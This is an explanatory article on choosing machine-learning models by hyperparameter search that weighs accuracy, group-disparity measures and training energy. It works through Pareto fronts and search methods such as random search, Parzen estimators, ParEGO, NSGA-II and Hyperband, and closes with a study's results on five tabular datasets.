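# Trade-offs among accuracy, group disparity and energy use when choosing a machine-learning model by large hyperparameter search

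## What is being searched, and what do accuracy, group disparity and energy use mean?

Hyperparameter search is a common way to build a prediction model when nobody knows in advance which kind of model suits the data. A developer trains many candidate models on one dataset, scores each one and keeps the best, which for a long time meant the most accurate. Researchers now also score candidates on other measures, including how differently a model treats groups such as women and men and how much electricity its training uses. The most accurate candidate is seldom the best on the other two, so the search ends with a set of models from which a person has to choose.

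Most of the research uses tables of data in which each row is a person and each column is a fact about that person, such as age, education or debt. One column holds the outcome the model should predict. *A Comprehensive Sustainable Framework for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Pagliari, Hill and colleagues, 2024) uses five such tables. The outcomes are whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a criminal defendant reoffends within two years, whether a law graduate passes the bar exam, whether a borrower defaults, and whether a seriously ill hospital patient survives 180 days. The income table, known as Adult, has 48,842 rows, and the hospital table has 9,105.

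All five outcomes have two possible values, which researchers label positive and negative. The positive value is not necessarily the good one. In data on reoffending, it usually marks the people who reoffended, so a wrong positive prediction can lead to someone being detained.

### Model families, hyperparameters and trials

A model family is a type of learning algorithm. Pagliari and colleagues searched five families, which cover most of the algorithms developers use on tabular data.

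| Family | How it turns a row into a prediction | Hyperparameters that Pagliari and colleagues varied |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Multiplies each column by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability | Strength of the penalty on large weights |
| Decision tree | Sorts people through a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as "older than 40?" | Maximum depth |
| Random forest | Averages many trees, each grown on a random part of the data | Number of trees, maximum depth, share of rows per tree |
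| Gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) | Adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left | Nine settings, including number of trees, maximum depth and learning rate |
| Neural network | Passes the columns through layers of weighted sums, with a nonlinear step between layers | Number of layers, size of each layer |

During training, the algorithm learns the model's parameters, such as the weights in a logistic regression or the tests in a tree, from the data. Hyperparameters are the settings that the developer fixes before training starts. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) draw this distinction at the start of their survey, *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*.

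These settings control how closely a model can follow its training data. A tree of depth 2 sorts people into at most four boxes. A tree of depth 20 can have more than a million boxes, far more than there are people in Adult, so it can put nearly every person in the training data in a separate box and reproduce almost every known outcome. Much of what it fits this way is accidental and does not recur in new data, which makes its predictions for new people worse. This is called overfitting. A tree that is too shallow misses real patterns.

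No formula gives the best depth for a particular dataset. Karl and colleagues describe the search as a "black-box" problem, in which developers can learn how good a setting is only by training a model with it and measuring the result. One such round, with one family and one choice of hyperparameters, is a trial. Pagliari and colleagues ran 2,000 trials on each dataset, which covers only a small fraction of the possible combinations. If each of XGBoost's nine settings could take only five values, that family alone would have almost two million combinations. Some settings also exist only in one family; the number of layers, for example, does not apply to a tree. Developers therefore use a search algorithm, which may be as simple as random drawing, to choose which combinations to try.

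### Training, validation and test data

A model's score on the people it learned from is a poor guide to how well it will do on new people, so developers split the data before they begin. With 10,000 rows, a typical split would be 6,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The algorithm fits each model's parameters on the training rows, and the developer compares trials by their scores on the validation rows. The developer uses the test rows only after the search is over, to measure the model or models it produced.

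The third part guards against an error that comes from choosing a model by its score on the second. Any score on a limited number of people depends partly on luck, so picking the highest of 2,000 scores makes the winner look better than it is. This selection optimism arises even if no single model overfits. Karl and colleagues therefore warn against using any test data during training or search, even indirectly, as when a developer fills in missing values using averages from the whole table, including the test rows. A single division of the data can also be lucky or unlucky. Cross-validation reduces that risk by repeating the training and scoring with different rows held out each time and averaging the scores.

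Practice is often less strict. Pagliari and colleagues describe splitting their data into 70% for training and 30% for testing, with no separate validation set, so it is unclear whether they published the same scores that guided their search.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of people for whom the prediction is right:

accuracy = correct predictions ÷ all predictions

An invented example illustrates each measure below. A model predicts whether each of 100 women and 100 men has a high income.

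| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| High income in fact (positive label) | 30 | 50 |
| – of these, predicted positive | 18 | 40 |
| Not high income in fact (negative label) | 70 | 50 |
| – of these, predicted positive | 7 | 10 |
| All positive predictions | 25 | 50 |
| All wrong predictions | 19 | 20 |

The model misses 12 high-earning women and wrongly flags 7 other women as high earners. For men, it makes 10 errors of each kind. It classifies 161 of the 200 people correctly, an accuracy of 0.805.

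Accuracy treats all errors alike, which may not suit the purpose. Karl and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic test, where calling a sick patient healthy usually does far more harm than calling a healthy one sick. Accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of people whose true label is positive. Here the base rate is 0.30 for women, 0.50 for men and 0.40 overall, so a model that answered "negative" for all 200 people would have an accuracy of 0.60. An accuracy figure means little without this baseline for the same data.

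### Three gaps between groups

Group disparity is a general term for a measured gap between groups. Researchers have proposed more than twenty ways to measure it, and three matter most in the literature on hyperparameter search.

The demographic parity gap compares how often each group receives a positive prediction. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, define it as an absolute difference:

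demographic parity gap = |positive-prediction rate of group 0 − positive-prediction rate of group 1|

In the example, the rates are 25 ÷ 100 for women and 50 ÷ 100 for men, so the gap is 0.25. The calculation does not use the true labels.

The equalized odds gap uses the true labels. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the criterion, which requires the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate to match across groups. The true-positive rate is the share of truly positive people whom the model predicts to be positive. It is 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60 for women and 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80 for men, a difference of 0.20. The false-positive rate is the share of truly negative people whom the model predicts to be positive. It is 7 ÷ 70 = 0.10 for women and 10 ÷ 50 = 0.20 for men, a difference of 0.10.

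The two differences have to be combined into one number, and conventions for doing this vary. *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to the free software toolkit Fairlearn, takes the larger difference, which gives 0.20. *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework* (Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) takes the average, which gives 0.15. Both numbers are called equalized odds, so readers comparing studies have to check which convention each one used.

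The loss gap asks for whom the model errs more:

loss gap = |average error in group 0 − average error in group 1|

If "error" means the share of wrong predictions, the loss gap in the example is |0.19 − 0.20| = 0.01. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) uses the same subtraction for several kinds of error, including the average squared error of models that predict a number.

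So one model has a gap of 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 or 0.01, depending on the definition. A demographic parity gap compares how often each group gets the loan, the interview or the police visit. A loss gap compares how well the model works for each group, but it can hide differences in the kind of error. This model makes about as many errors for women as for men, but most of its errors on women are failures to identify high earners.

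### The constant predictor

Two extreme models show how far the definitions can diverge. The perfect predictor is right about everyone, and the constant predictor here labels everyone "negative". The equalized odds gap below is the larger of the two differences.

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model from the example | 0.805 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
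| Perfect predictor | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant predictor | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The perfect predictor has a demographic parity gap of 0.20 because the groups' base rates are 0.50 and 0.30. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for ruling out a model that makes no mistakes. They add that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Fairlearn's guide says the measure makes sense when past discrimination has skewed the recorded labels, or when the labels are correct but describe an unjust state of affairs. In these cases, a model that reproduces the base rates would repeat the discrimination or injustice in its predictions.

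The constant predictor has a demographic parity gap of zero because it predicts "positive" for 0% of women and 0% of men. But it is wrong about every high earner, or 30% of the women and 50% of the men, so its loss gap is 0.20. Predicting "positive" for everyone would give the same loss gap, with error rates of 0.70 for women and 0.50 for men. The loss gap of a constant predictor always equals the difference in base rates. Zhao and Gordon consider the extreme case, where everyone in one group is positive and everyone in the other is negative. A constant predictor is then right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other, so its loss gap is 1.

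Equalized odds does not catch it either. Hardt and colleagues point out that constant answers satisfy their criterion trivially, because both rates are 0 (or both 1) in every group. This undercuts a claim that appears both in their paper and in Fairlearn's guide, namely that equalized odds enforces equally high accuracy across groups. The arithmetic shows why. A group's error rate is

base rate × (1 − true-positive rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

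If two groups have the same true-positive and false-positive rates but different base rates, their error rates differ unless the model's false-negative rate equals its false-positive rate.

Pagliari and colleagues define the group disparity their search minimises as a demographic parity gap, but elsewhere in the paper they say they measure it as the difference in average loss. The table above shows that these two measures can rank models in opposite orders. The least disparate model they report for Adult has an accuracy of 0.767 and a disparity of 0.000. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted this for everyone would do about as well, and the reported model may do little more than that.

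### Energy and emissions

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts, so energy is power multiplied by time. One watt for one second is one joule, and one watt for one hour is one watt-hour, or 3,600 joules. Electricity bills use the kilowatt-hour, which is 3.6 million joules. A processor that draws 80 watts and trains a model in five seconds uses 400 joules, or about a ninth of a watt-hour, the same amount a 2-kilowatt space heater uses in a fifth of a second.

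Emissions depend on where the electricity comes from. CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, the documentation of the tracking software that Pagliari and colleagues used, gives the formula:

emissions = energy × carbon intensity

Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas released per kilowatt-hour of electricity, measured in grams of CO2-equivalent, which converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. CodeCarbon's values for American states range from 24 grams in Vermont to 893 in West Virginia, with 350 for the country as a whole. The 400-joule training run would emit about 0.003 grams in Vermont and 0.1 grams in West Virginia, about 37 times as much for the same model.

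Energy is a better measure than emissions for comparing models. If every trial runs on electricity with the same carbon intensity, emissions and energy give the same ranking. Across studies, emissions depend on the computer's location as well as the model's electricity use. Energy figures are also uncertain, because software often estimates power draw instead of measuring it. The energy of a trial normally covers training that one model, while the energy of a search covers all its trials, including those for models the developer discards. A search of 2,000 trials at 400 joules each uses 0.22 kilowatt-hours.

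### Dominance and the Pareto front

With three numbers for each trial, the developer can start to compare. Suppose that a small search has produced six models:

| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Training energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.17 | 400 J |
| B | 0.85 | 0.12 | 90 J |
| C | 0.83 | 0.06 | 150 J |
| D | 0.82 | 0.10 | 200 J |
| E | 0.80 | 0.14 | 10 J |
| F | 0.76 | 0.00 | 5 J |

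Model F is a constant predictor. High accuracy is good, and so are a small gap and low energy.

One model dominates another when it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Karl and colleagues write the rule for quantities that should be small, so the error rate, 1 − accuracy, replaces accuracy. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the three quantities for one model and c′₁, c′₂ and c′₃ are those for another, the first model dominates when cᵢ ≤ c′ᵢ for every i and cⱼ < c′ⱼ for at least one j.

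C dominates D because it is more accurate (0.83 against 0.82), has a smaller gap (0.06 against 0.10) and took less energy to train (150 against 200 joules). D is never the better choice, whatever weight a developer puts on the three measures.

There is no other pair in which one model dominates the other. A is the most accurate of the six, so nothing can dominate it. F has the smallest gap and the lowest energy use, so nothing can dominate it either. Only A is more accurate than B, and A has a wider gap. Only A and B are more accurate than C, and both have wider gaps. Only F used less energy than E, and F is less accurate. A, B, C, E and F form the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model in the search dominates. It is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

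Which models are on the front depends on what the developer measures. Without the energy column, E would drop out, because B, C and D are all more accurate and have smaller gaps. Without the gap column, C would drop out, because B is more accurate and used less energy. If the developer measured loss gaps instead of demographic parity gaps and base rates differed between the groups, F's gap would no longer be zero, and only its energy use of 5 joules would guarantee it a place. A constant predictor like F therefore often appears on fronts of this kind, and its presence there doesn't show that it is useful.

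*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) states that a developer can discard dominated models "without loss of optimality". This is mathematically true if the measures capture everything of value and the scores are exact. If D were a single small decision tree that a loan officer could read and C were a neural network, there might be good reason to keep D. The scores are also inexact, and the difference in accuracy between C and D amounts to ten people in 1,000 test rows.

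The front also depends on which trials the search ran. A seventh trial with an accuracy of 0.85, a gap of 0.05 and 80 joules would dominate B, C and D. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs*, note that in real problems a search rarely reaches the true front, which the best possible settings would produce, and finds only an approximation. To compare two approximations, researchers often use the hypervolume, which is the area or volume of outcomes that a front dominates, measured from a fixed worst point.

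The front lists candidates, and the developer still has to choose among them. Moving from A to B lowers accuracy by one percentage point, narrows the gap by five points and saves 310 joules, a trade many developers would accept. Moving from B to C lowers accuracy by two more points and uses 60 joules more, but halves the gap. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the model is for and who is affected by its errors, which the table doesn't show. Karl and colleagues see an advantage in choosing after the search, because people who know the application can look at the actual options before deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

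## How does a search over thousands of models find the trade-offs?

A search can train only a small share of the possible models, so its Pareto front depends on its method for choosing which settings to try. Random search chooses settings without using earlier results. Other methods use those results to choose later settings, or stop weak trials early to save computing time.

### Random search

The developer sets a range for each hyperparameter, such as a tree depth between 2 and 20, and the program draws every value at random. It trains and scores a model with those values, then draws again. Earlier results don't affect later draws, so a hundred computers can run a hundred trials at once. After the last trial, the program finds the Pareto front.

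Grid search, once the main alternative, tries every combination of a few chosen values. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) found that random search produced models as good or better in a small fraction of the computing time, because most hyperparameters have little effect on the score. With two hyperparameters and nine trials, a grid tests three values of each, while random search tests nine. If only one of the two affects the score, the grid tests each of its three values three times.

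If a search draws n hyperparameter settings at random, the chance that at least one is among the best 5% is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 95% for 60 trials, however many hyperparameters there are. Finding a whole Pareto front is harder, because it requires good models at many balances of accuracy and disparity, and the settings that give a particular balance may be rare.

Bergstra and Bengio proposed random search as the baseline for judging more sophisticated methods, and it has proved hard to beat. In the 2020 paper *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization with Application to Fairness*, Schmucker, Donini and colleagues tuned XGBoost on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. They minimized the error rate and the demographic parity gap over 80 trials and repeated each search five times. Random search produced fronts of about the same quality as several far more elaborate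 methods.

### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

The tree-structured Parzen estimator learns from earlier trials. Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, introduced it in 2011, and Pagliari and colleagues used a version for several measures through Optuna, a free software package. With a single score, such as the error rate, it works as follows:

1. Train some models with random settings. Bergstra and colleagues started with 30.
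2. Sort all trials by error and put the best share, γ, in a "good" group. They set γ to 0.15.
3. Estimate two densities, which describe how thickly past trials cluster around each setting x. The density l(x) comes from the good trials and g(x) from all the others.
4. Draw candidate settings from l (they drew 100) and train the candidate with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x).
5. Add the result to the record and return to step 2.

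A Parzen estimator builds a density by placing a small bell curve on each past value and adding up the curves. It also mixes in the original range, so it doesn't rule out untried values. For a choice between categories, it uses adjusted counts.

The word "tree-structured" refers to settings that exist only if another setting has a certain value. For example, a neural network with two layers has no third-layer size, so the estimator draws the number of layers first and then a size for each of those layers.

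The ratio l/g follows from a criterion called expected improvement, the average amount by which a new trial's error y would fall below a cutoff y*. Trials above the cutoff count as zero:

EI(x) = ∫ (y* − y) p(y|x) dy, taken over all y below y*

Here y* is the error that separates the good group from the rest. Bayes' rule replaces p(y|x) with p(x|y)p(y)/p(x). Below the cutoff, p(x|y) is simply l(x), which doesn't depend on y and can move outside the integral. What remains inside is the same for every candidate. The denominator p(x) is γl(x) + (1 − γ)g(x), so

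EI(x) ∝ [γ + (1 − γ) · g(x)/l(x)]⁻¹

This is largest where l/g is largest. Multiplying the right-hand side by γ gives the probability that a trial with setting x will land in the good group. Some invented densities for tree depth, with γ = 0.15, show the effect:

| Depth | l | g | l/g | Probability of landing in the good group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.35 |
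| 15 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.15 |

The search would try depth 7 next. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (2023) notes that expected improvement and probability of improvement are equivalent in this method. The estimator therefore favors settings that are likely to beat the cutoff, regardless of how far they might beat it.

Pagliari and colleagues print this formula with y*, an error rate, in both places where γ, a share of trials, belongs. The mistake probably did not affect their results, because they ran the search with Optuna, and any value between 0 and 1 in place of γ would rank the candidates in the same order.

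### Hypervolume, and how a useless model can inflate it

Step 2 of the estimator sorts trials from best to worst, which is impossible when one model has a lower error and another has a smaller gap between groups. Many methods instead score each model by how much it adds to the front's hypervolume.

Take the error rates and demographic parity gaps of models A, B, C and F from the six-model example, and use an error of 1 and a gap of 1 as the worst point. The dominated area divides into four strips:

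| Error from | to | Smallest gap available | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 (A) | 0.01 × 0.83 = 0.0083 |
| 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 (B) | 0.02 × 0.88 = 0.0176 |
| 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.06 (C) | 0.07 × 0.94 = 0.0658 |
| 0.24 | 1 | 0 (F) | 0.76 × 1 = 0.7600 |

The hypervolume is 0.8517. On its own, model F, the constant predictor, would give 0.76, while model A, the most accurate of the six, would give only 0.71. Without C, the other three models still reach 0.8475, so C adds just 0.0042, although it may be the model a developer wants.

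A search can therefore achieve a large hypervolume with a model that gives everyone the same answer. This happens because the worst point is so distant that models earn credit for beating outcomes nobody would consider. With the worst point at an error of 0.24 and a gap of 0.20, F adds nothing and the total falls to 0.0117, of which C contributes 0.0042, more than a third.

Schmucker and colleagues measured hypervolume from a worst point with an error of 1 and a gap of 1. A constant predictor on Adult then has a hypervolume of about 0.76, so any method that finds such a model early will have a hypervolume close to the other methods'. This weakens one piece of evidence for random search. In later experiments, they plotted each method's shortfall from a pooled front on a logarithmic scale, which makes small differences visible.

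### Choosing trials by hypervolume

In *Multiobjective Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, Ozaki, Tanigaki and colleagues (2022) extended the estimator to several measures by changing how it forms the good group. Their method first ranks the trials by dominance. Models on the front have rank 1, models that only rank-1 models dominate have rank 2, and so on. On error and parity gap, A, B, C and F have rank 1, D has rank 2 because only C dominates it, and E has rank 3 because D dominates it.

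The method fills the good group rank by rank. When a rank has more models than the group has room for, it adds them one at a time, always taking the one that increases the hypervolume most. It measures the hypervolume from a point 10% beyond the worst values in that rank.

Suppose the good group has room for two of the six models. The worst point is then an error of 0.264 and a gap of 0.187. The search adds C first because it dominates the largest area. F would then add 0.00144 to that area, B 0.00134 and A 0.00051, so the search adds F second. Even with a close worst point, F, the constant predictor, narrowly beats B, so its settings help shape the density from which the search draws its next candidates.

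The rest works much as before, except that models with larger hypervolume contributions get more weight in l. In most of the benchmark tests, Ozaki and colleagues' method came closer to the true front than rival methods did with the same limited number of trials.

They choose each trial by its expected hypervolume improvement, the average amount a candidate would add to the hypervolume. Suppose a candidate has an even chance of two results. One is an error of 0.16 with a gap of 0.05, which would dominate C and add 0.0014 to the hypervolume. The other is an error of 0.20 with a gap of 0.15, which B dominates, so it would add nothing, and the expected improvement is 0.0007. Methods that calculate this directly become slow with many measures, because the time taken by the usual way of computing hypervolume grows exponentially with their number.

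### Random weights

Scalarization avoids computing hypervolume by combining the measures into one number. Schmucker and colleagues describe a simple version. In each round, the program draws random weights that add up to 1, calculates the weighted sum of the measures for every past trial, and uses an ordinary single-score method to choose the next trial. Changing the weights sends the search toward different parts of the front. They found this version about ten times faster per trial than one rival method and about a hundred times faster than two methods based on hypervolume.

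The weights decide where the search spends its effort. With error and parity gap, the best of the four models depends on the weight on error as follows:

| Weight on error | Best weighted sum | Share of random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.46 | F | 46% |
| 0.46 to 0.75 | C | 29% |
| 0.75 to 0.83 | B | 8% |
| 0.83 to 1 | A | 17% |

Almost half of the rounds would direct the search toward the constant predictor. Energy runs to hundreds of joules in this example, so it would outweigh the other two measures unless the program rescales it.

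A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Add a model G with an error of 0.16 and a gap of 0.10. No other model dominates it, but for every choice of weights either B or C has a lower sum. ParEGO, a method that Joshua Knowles published in 2006, avoids this with a different score:

score = largest of the weighted measures + 0.05 × their sum

With weights of 0.4 on error and 0.6 on the gap, G scores 0.070, C 0.073, B 0.079, F 0.101 and A 0.110. The search would aim at G because it has the lowest score. With the same weights, the plain weighted sum would be lowest for F.

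### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary methods keep a population of settings and generate new ones from the best. NSGA-II, the best-known method for optimizing several measures at once, sorts the population by dominance rank and favors models in sparsely populated parts of the front.

d'Alosio and Moussa (2026), in *FairRF*, used it to tune random forests for accuracy and demographic parity gap. Each member of the population is a set of five hyperparameters plus a sixth number, the share of training rows in which the program flips the recorded sex, race or age group. They started with 50 random members and ran 25 generations:

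- With 60% probability, crossover cuts two parents' lists of settings at a random point and swaps the ends.
- With 20% probability, a child undergoes mutation, which redraws each of its settings with a probability of about one in six.
- The program trains and scores the new models, and the best settings pass to the next generation.

A run took about ten minutes on a machine with 32 processors. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, they compared the average model on the final front with two alternatives:

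| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned random forest, no flipping | 0.841 | 0.191 |
| Random search over the same settings, with flipping | 0.842 | 0.180 |
| FairRF | 0.856 | 0.164 |

Evolutionary search beat random search only slightly here, and the gains on other datasets were uneven. On COMPAS, with race as the attribute, accuracy rose from 0.653 to 0.671, while the gap fell only from 0.152 to 0.150. The advantage over the tuned forest also combines the effect of the search method with that of flipping group labels, a form of bias mitigation that would alter the results under any search method. The paper is inconsistent about whether the scores that guided the search came from validation or test data, which makes small differences harder to trust.

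They describe calculating hypervolume from a reference point 0.5 beyond the worst value of each measure. If they used only accuracy and the parity gap, every front would dominate an area of at least 0.25. Most of the hypervolumes they report are smaller, some below 0.05, so the calculation must have differed from the description.

In an earlier study, *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries* (2022), Tizpaz-Niari, Kumar and colleagues used a simpler search because they considered NSGA-II too slow. They required each model's accuracy to be no more than one percentage point below that of the default settings. Their program mutated earlier settings, favoring recent ones, and kept new settings that produced the highest or lowest disparity so far. In four-hour searches, repeated ten times, mutation found significantly wider ranges of disparity than random search in five cases.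 Guiding the mutations by which lines of the software's code they ran brought no further gain.

### Stopping weak trials early

Training every candidate to the end wastes computing time on models that look poor from the start. Successive halving trains many models briefly, keeps the best fraction, gives the survivors more training and repeats. Despite the name, programs often keep a third rather than half. With 81 XGBoost settings and a maximum of 81 trees, the schedule looks like this:

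| Round | Models | Trees per model | Trees in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The whole schedule costs 405 trees, the same as training five models in full. Training all 81 would cost 6,561.

The search may drop a model that learns slowly, for example because of a low learning rate, before its quality is clear. Hyperband guards against this by running several schedules, from one that starts many models on very little training to one that trains a few models in full. In this example, the five schedules would start with 81, 34, 15, 8 and 5 models.

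Both methods have to rank partly trained models, which again requires a single number for each. Schmucker and colleagues scored each candidate under 100 random weightings of the measures and ranked it by its best score, so a model could stay in the search by doing well under just one weighting. When tuning neural networks on Adult and COMPAS, they reached larger hypervolumes in much less time than the methods that trained every model fully. The advantage also held with three and four measures.

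The main advantage was speed. Among XGBoost models on Adult with a parity gap of at most 0.1, the lowest error was 0.159, compared with 0.160 for an existing method that searched under that limit from the start. If the limit changed to 0.05, the existing method would need a new search, but the front already has models for other limits.

Early stopping makes it harder to compare models' energy use. A model stopped after one tree has used very little electricity, so its figure is not comparable with that of a finished model. A search that includes energy as a measure has to compare models at the same stage of training, or its Pareto front will fill up with unfinished models.

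### Why a third measure enlarges the front

Each added measure gives a model one more way to stay on the front, as energy use did for E in the six-model example. Suppose a search produces 2,000 models, the measures are unrelated and there are no ties. The tenth most accurate model is on a two-measure front only if it has the smallest gap among the ten most accurate, which has a probability of 1/10. Adding the corresponding probabilities for all 2,000 models, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/2,000, gives an expected front of about 8 models. The same reasoning gives about 34 models for three measures and 98 for four.

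The front will contain fewer models if the measures tend to improve together, for example if small models have both low energy use and small gaps, and more if improving one measure tends to worsen another. *Hyperparameter Importance Analysis for Multi-Objective AutoML* (Theodorakopoulos, Stahl and Lindauer, 2024) warns that with more than three measures, a large fraction of all settings can end up on the front, in which case the search has narrowed the choice very little.

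### Which hyperparameters matter for which measure

A hyperparameter that strongly affects energy use may hardly affect accuracy, and knowing this can reduce the number of trials a search needs. Theodorakopoulos and colleagues tested for such differences by running 1,000 trials with randomly drawn settings and training another model to predict the results from the settings. They then measured how much of the variation in the predictions came from each hyperparameter, first with nearly all the weight on accuracy and then as they shifted the weight to a second measure, such as energy use.

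For image-recognition networks, the number of layers strongly influenced the energy used for predictions, while data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of images) mattered for accuracy. For neural networks on Adult, with race as the attribute, the learning rate and the number of neurons mattered across the whole range from low error to a small demographic parity gap.

The training algorithm's beta_1 setting, which controls how much each update draws on earlier ones, also appeared important on Adult. One method of analysis linked it mainly to error, and the other linked it mainly to the parity gap. The authors could not explain this result, so it is a weak basis for advice on how to narrow a gap.

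Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues found a more interpretable pattern in random forests, where two settings separated low-disparity from high-disparity models on several datasets. Disparity was larger when each split could consider only a random subset of the columns, and when every leaf had to hold a minimum share of the data. The minimum leaf size may increase disparity by grouping members of a small group with a majority whose outcomes decide the prediction.

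On the Adult dataset, with sex as the attribute, the gap in true-positive rate between women and men ranged from 0.1 to 23 percentage points among logistic regressions within one percentage point of the highest accuracy. The true range is probably narrower, because these are the extremes of a very large number of trials. Even so, choosing by accuracy alone would leave the gap largely to chance.

Theodorakopoulos, Wever and Lindauer (2026), in *Dynamic Hyperparameter Importance for Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization*, used such differences during the search. Their method extends ParEGO. Once a third of the trials are done, it estimates which hyperparameters matter most under the current weights on the objectives. It then tunes the smallest set that accounts for 80% of the predicted gain and fixes the rest at the best values so far. One trial in ten still uses fully random settings, in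 case the estimate is wrong.

On benchmark tasks that simulate real tuning problems, this improved the final front by 62% over standard ParEGO. It also overtook the multi-objective Parzen estimator and a method based on expected hypervolume improvement within the first fifth of the trials. These tasks were chosen because hyperparameter importance shifts with the objective weights, which favors the method, but it also beat ParEGO on randomly selected tasks.

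The extra calculation took about 9 seconds per trial on those tasks. If the method needed 400 trials where ParEGO needed 500, it would save time only when training one model takes more than 36 seconds. Many models for tabular data train faster than that, so a plain random search or Parzen estimator with more trials may work better in the same computing time.

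## What did a search that measured all three find?

Most of the searches described so far compared models on accuracy and a group disparity. In a study published in July 2024, Pagliari and colleagues at the bank JPMorgan also recorded emissions for every trial. They developed their framework, FPIG (fair, private, interpretable and green), because regulators increasingly expect banks to consider such qualities when choosing a model.

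The search ran 2,000 trials on each of the five datasets, using a machine with 16 processors and 64 gigabytes of memory. The largest dataset, Loan Default, has 139,202 records, and the search used a random sample of 40,000 of them. Each trial used one of the five model families and one set of hyperparameters, and CodeCarbon tracked its emissions. The protected attribute in every dataset was sex, with two groups.

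The search also optimized a fourth measure, a score for how hard a model is to explain. The authors chose these scores themselves, giving 1 to logistic regression and single trees, 2 to random forests and XGBoost, and 3 to neural networks.

### Privacy noise in the training data

Trials also differed in how much noise the training data contained. The authors used differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any one person's record can affect a result. A randomized procedure M meets it at level ε if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

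P[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a small allowance for exceptions. At ε = 0.5, and leaving δ aside, one person's record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.65. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which is hardly a restriction.

A program called DPView turned each training set into twenty artificial ones with the same number of rows, at levels from 0.5 to 10. A trial could use one of these or the original data. Some models are listed with a level of 10.5, which is outside that range and seems to stand for the original data.

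Noise can lower a model's accuracy and change its disparity, regardless of the model's family or settings. The study's results therefore mix the effects of noise and hyperparameters.

### The winning models

For each dataset, the authors list the best model on each measure and a compromise. To find the compromise, they rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 across the 2,000 trials and chose the trial with the lowest value of

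(1 − accuracy) + disparity + emissions

The emissions below are in milligrams of CO2-equivalent, and "none" stands for the level of 10.5.

| Dataset | Best on | Family | Accuracy | Disparity | Noise level ε | Emissions (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Accuracy | XGBoost | 0.861 | 0.167 | none | 3.92 |
| | Disparity | XGBoost | 0.767 | 0.000 | 10 | 3.18 |
| | Emissions | Decision tree | 0.726 | 0.446 | none | 2.26 |
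| | Equal weighting | XGBoost | 0.767 | 0.000 | 10 | 3.05 |
| COMPAS | Accuracy | Decision tree | 0.671 | 0.095 | none | 0.165 |
| | Disparity | XGBoost | 0.460 | 0.000 | 0.5 | 0.659 |
| | Emissions | Decision tree | 0.630 | 0.079 | 1.5 | 0.070 |
| | Equal weighting | Logistic regression | 0.614 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.502 |
| LSAC (bar exam) | Accuracy | Neural network | 0.949 | 0.003 | none | 97.1 |
| | All other criteria | XGBoost | 0.946 | 0.000 | 2 | 0.758 |
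| Loan Default | Accuracy | Neural network | 0.999 | 0.013 | none | 256 |
| | Disparity and emissions | Decision tree | 0.745 | 0.000 | none | 3.59 |
| | Equal weighting | Random forest | 0.848 | 0.0003 | none | 14.4 |
| Support2 (hospital) | Accuracy | XGBoost | 0.977 | 0.026 | none | 3.01 |
| | Disparity | XGBoost | 0.255 | 0.000 | 2.5 | 1.64 |
| | Emissions | Decision tree | 0.913 | 0.021 | none | 0.616 |
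| | Equal weighting | Decision tree | 0.956 | 0.005 | none | 0.702 |

The emissions are tiny. The highest figure, 256 milligrams, corresponds to about 2,600 joules at the American average of 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, enough to run a 2-kilowatt heater for 1.3 seconds. But the ratios between models are large. On LSAC, the neural network emitted about 128 times as much as the XGBoost model and correctly classified three more students in every 1,000.

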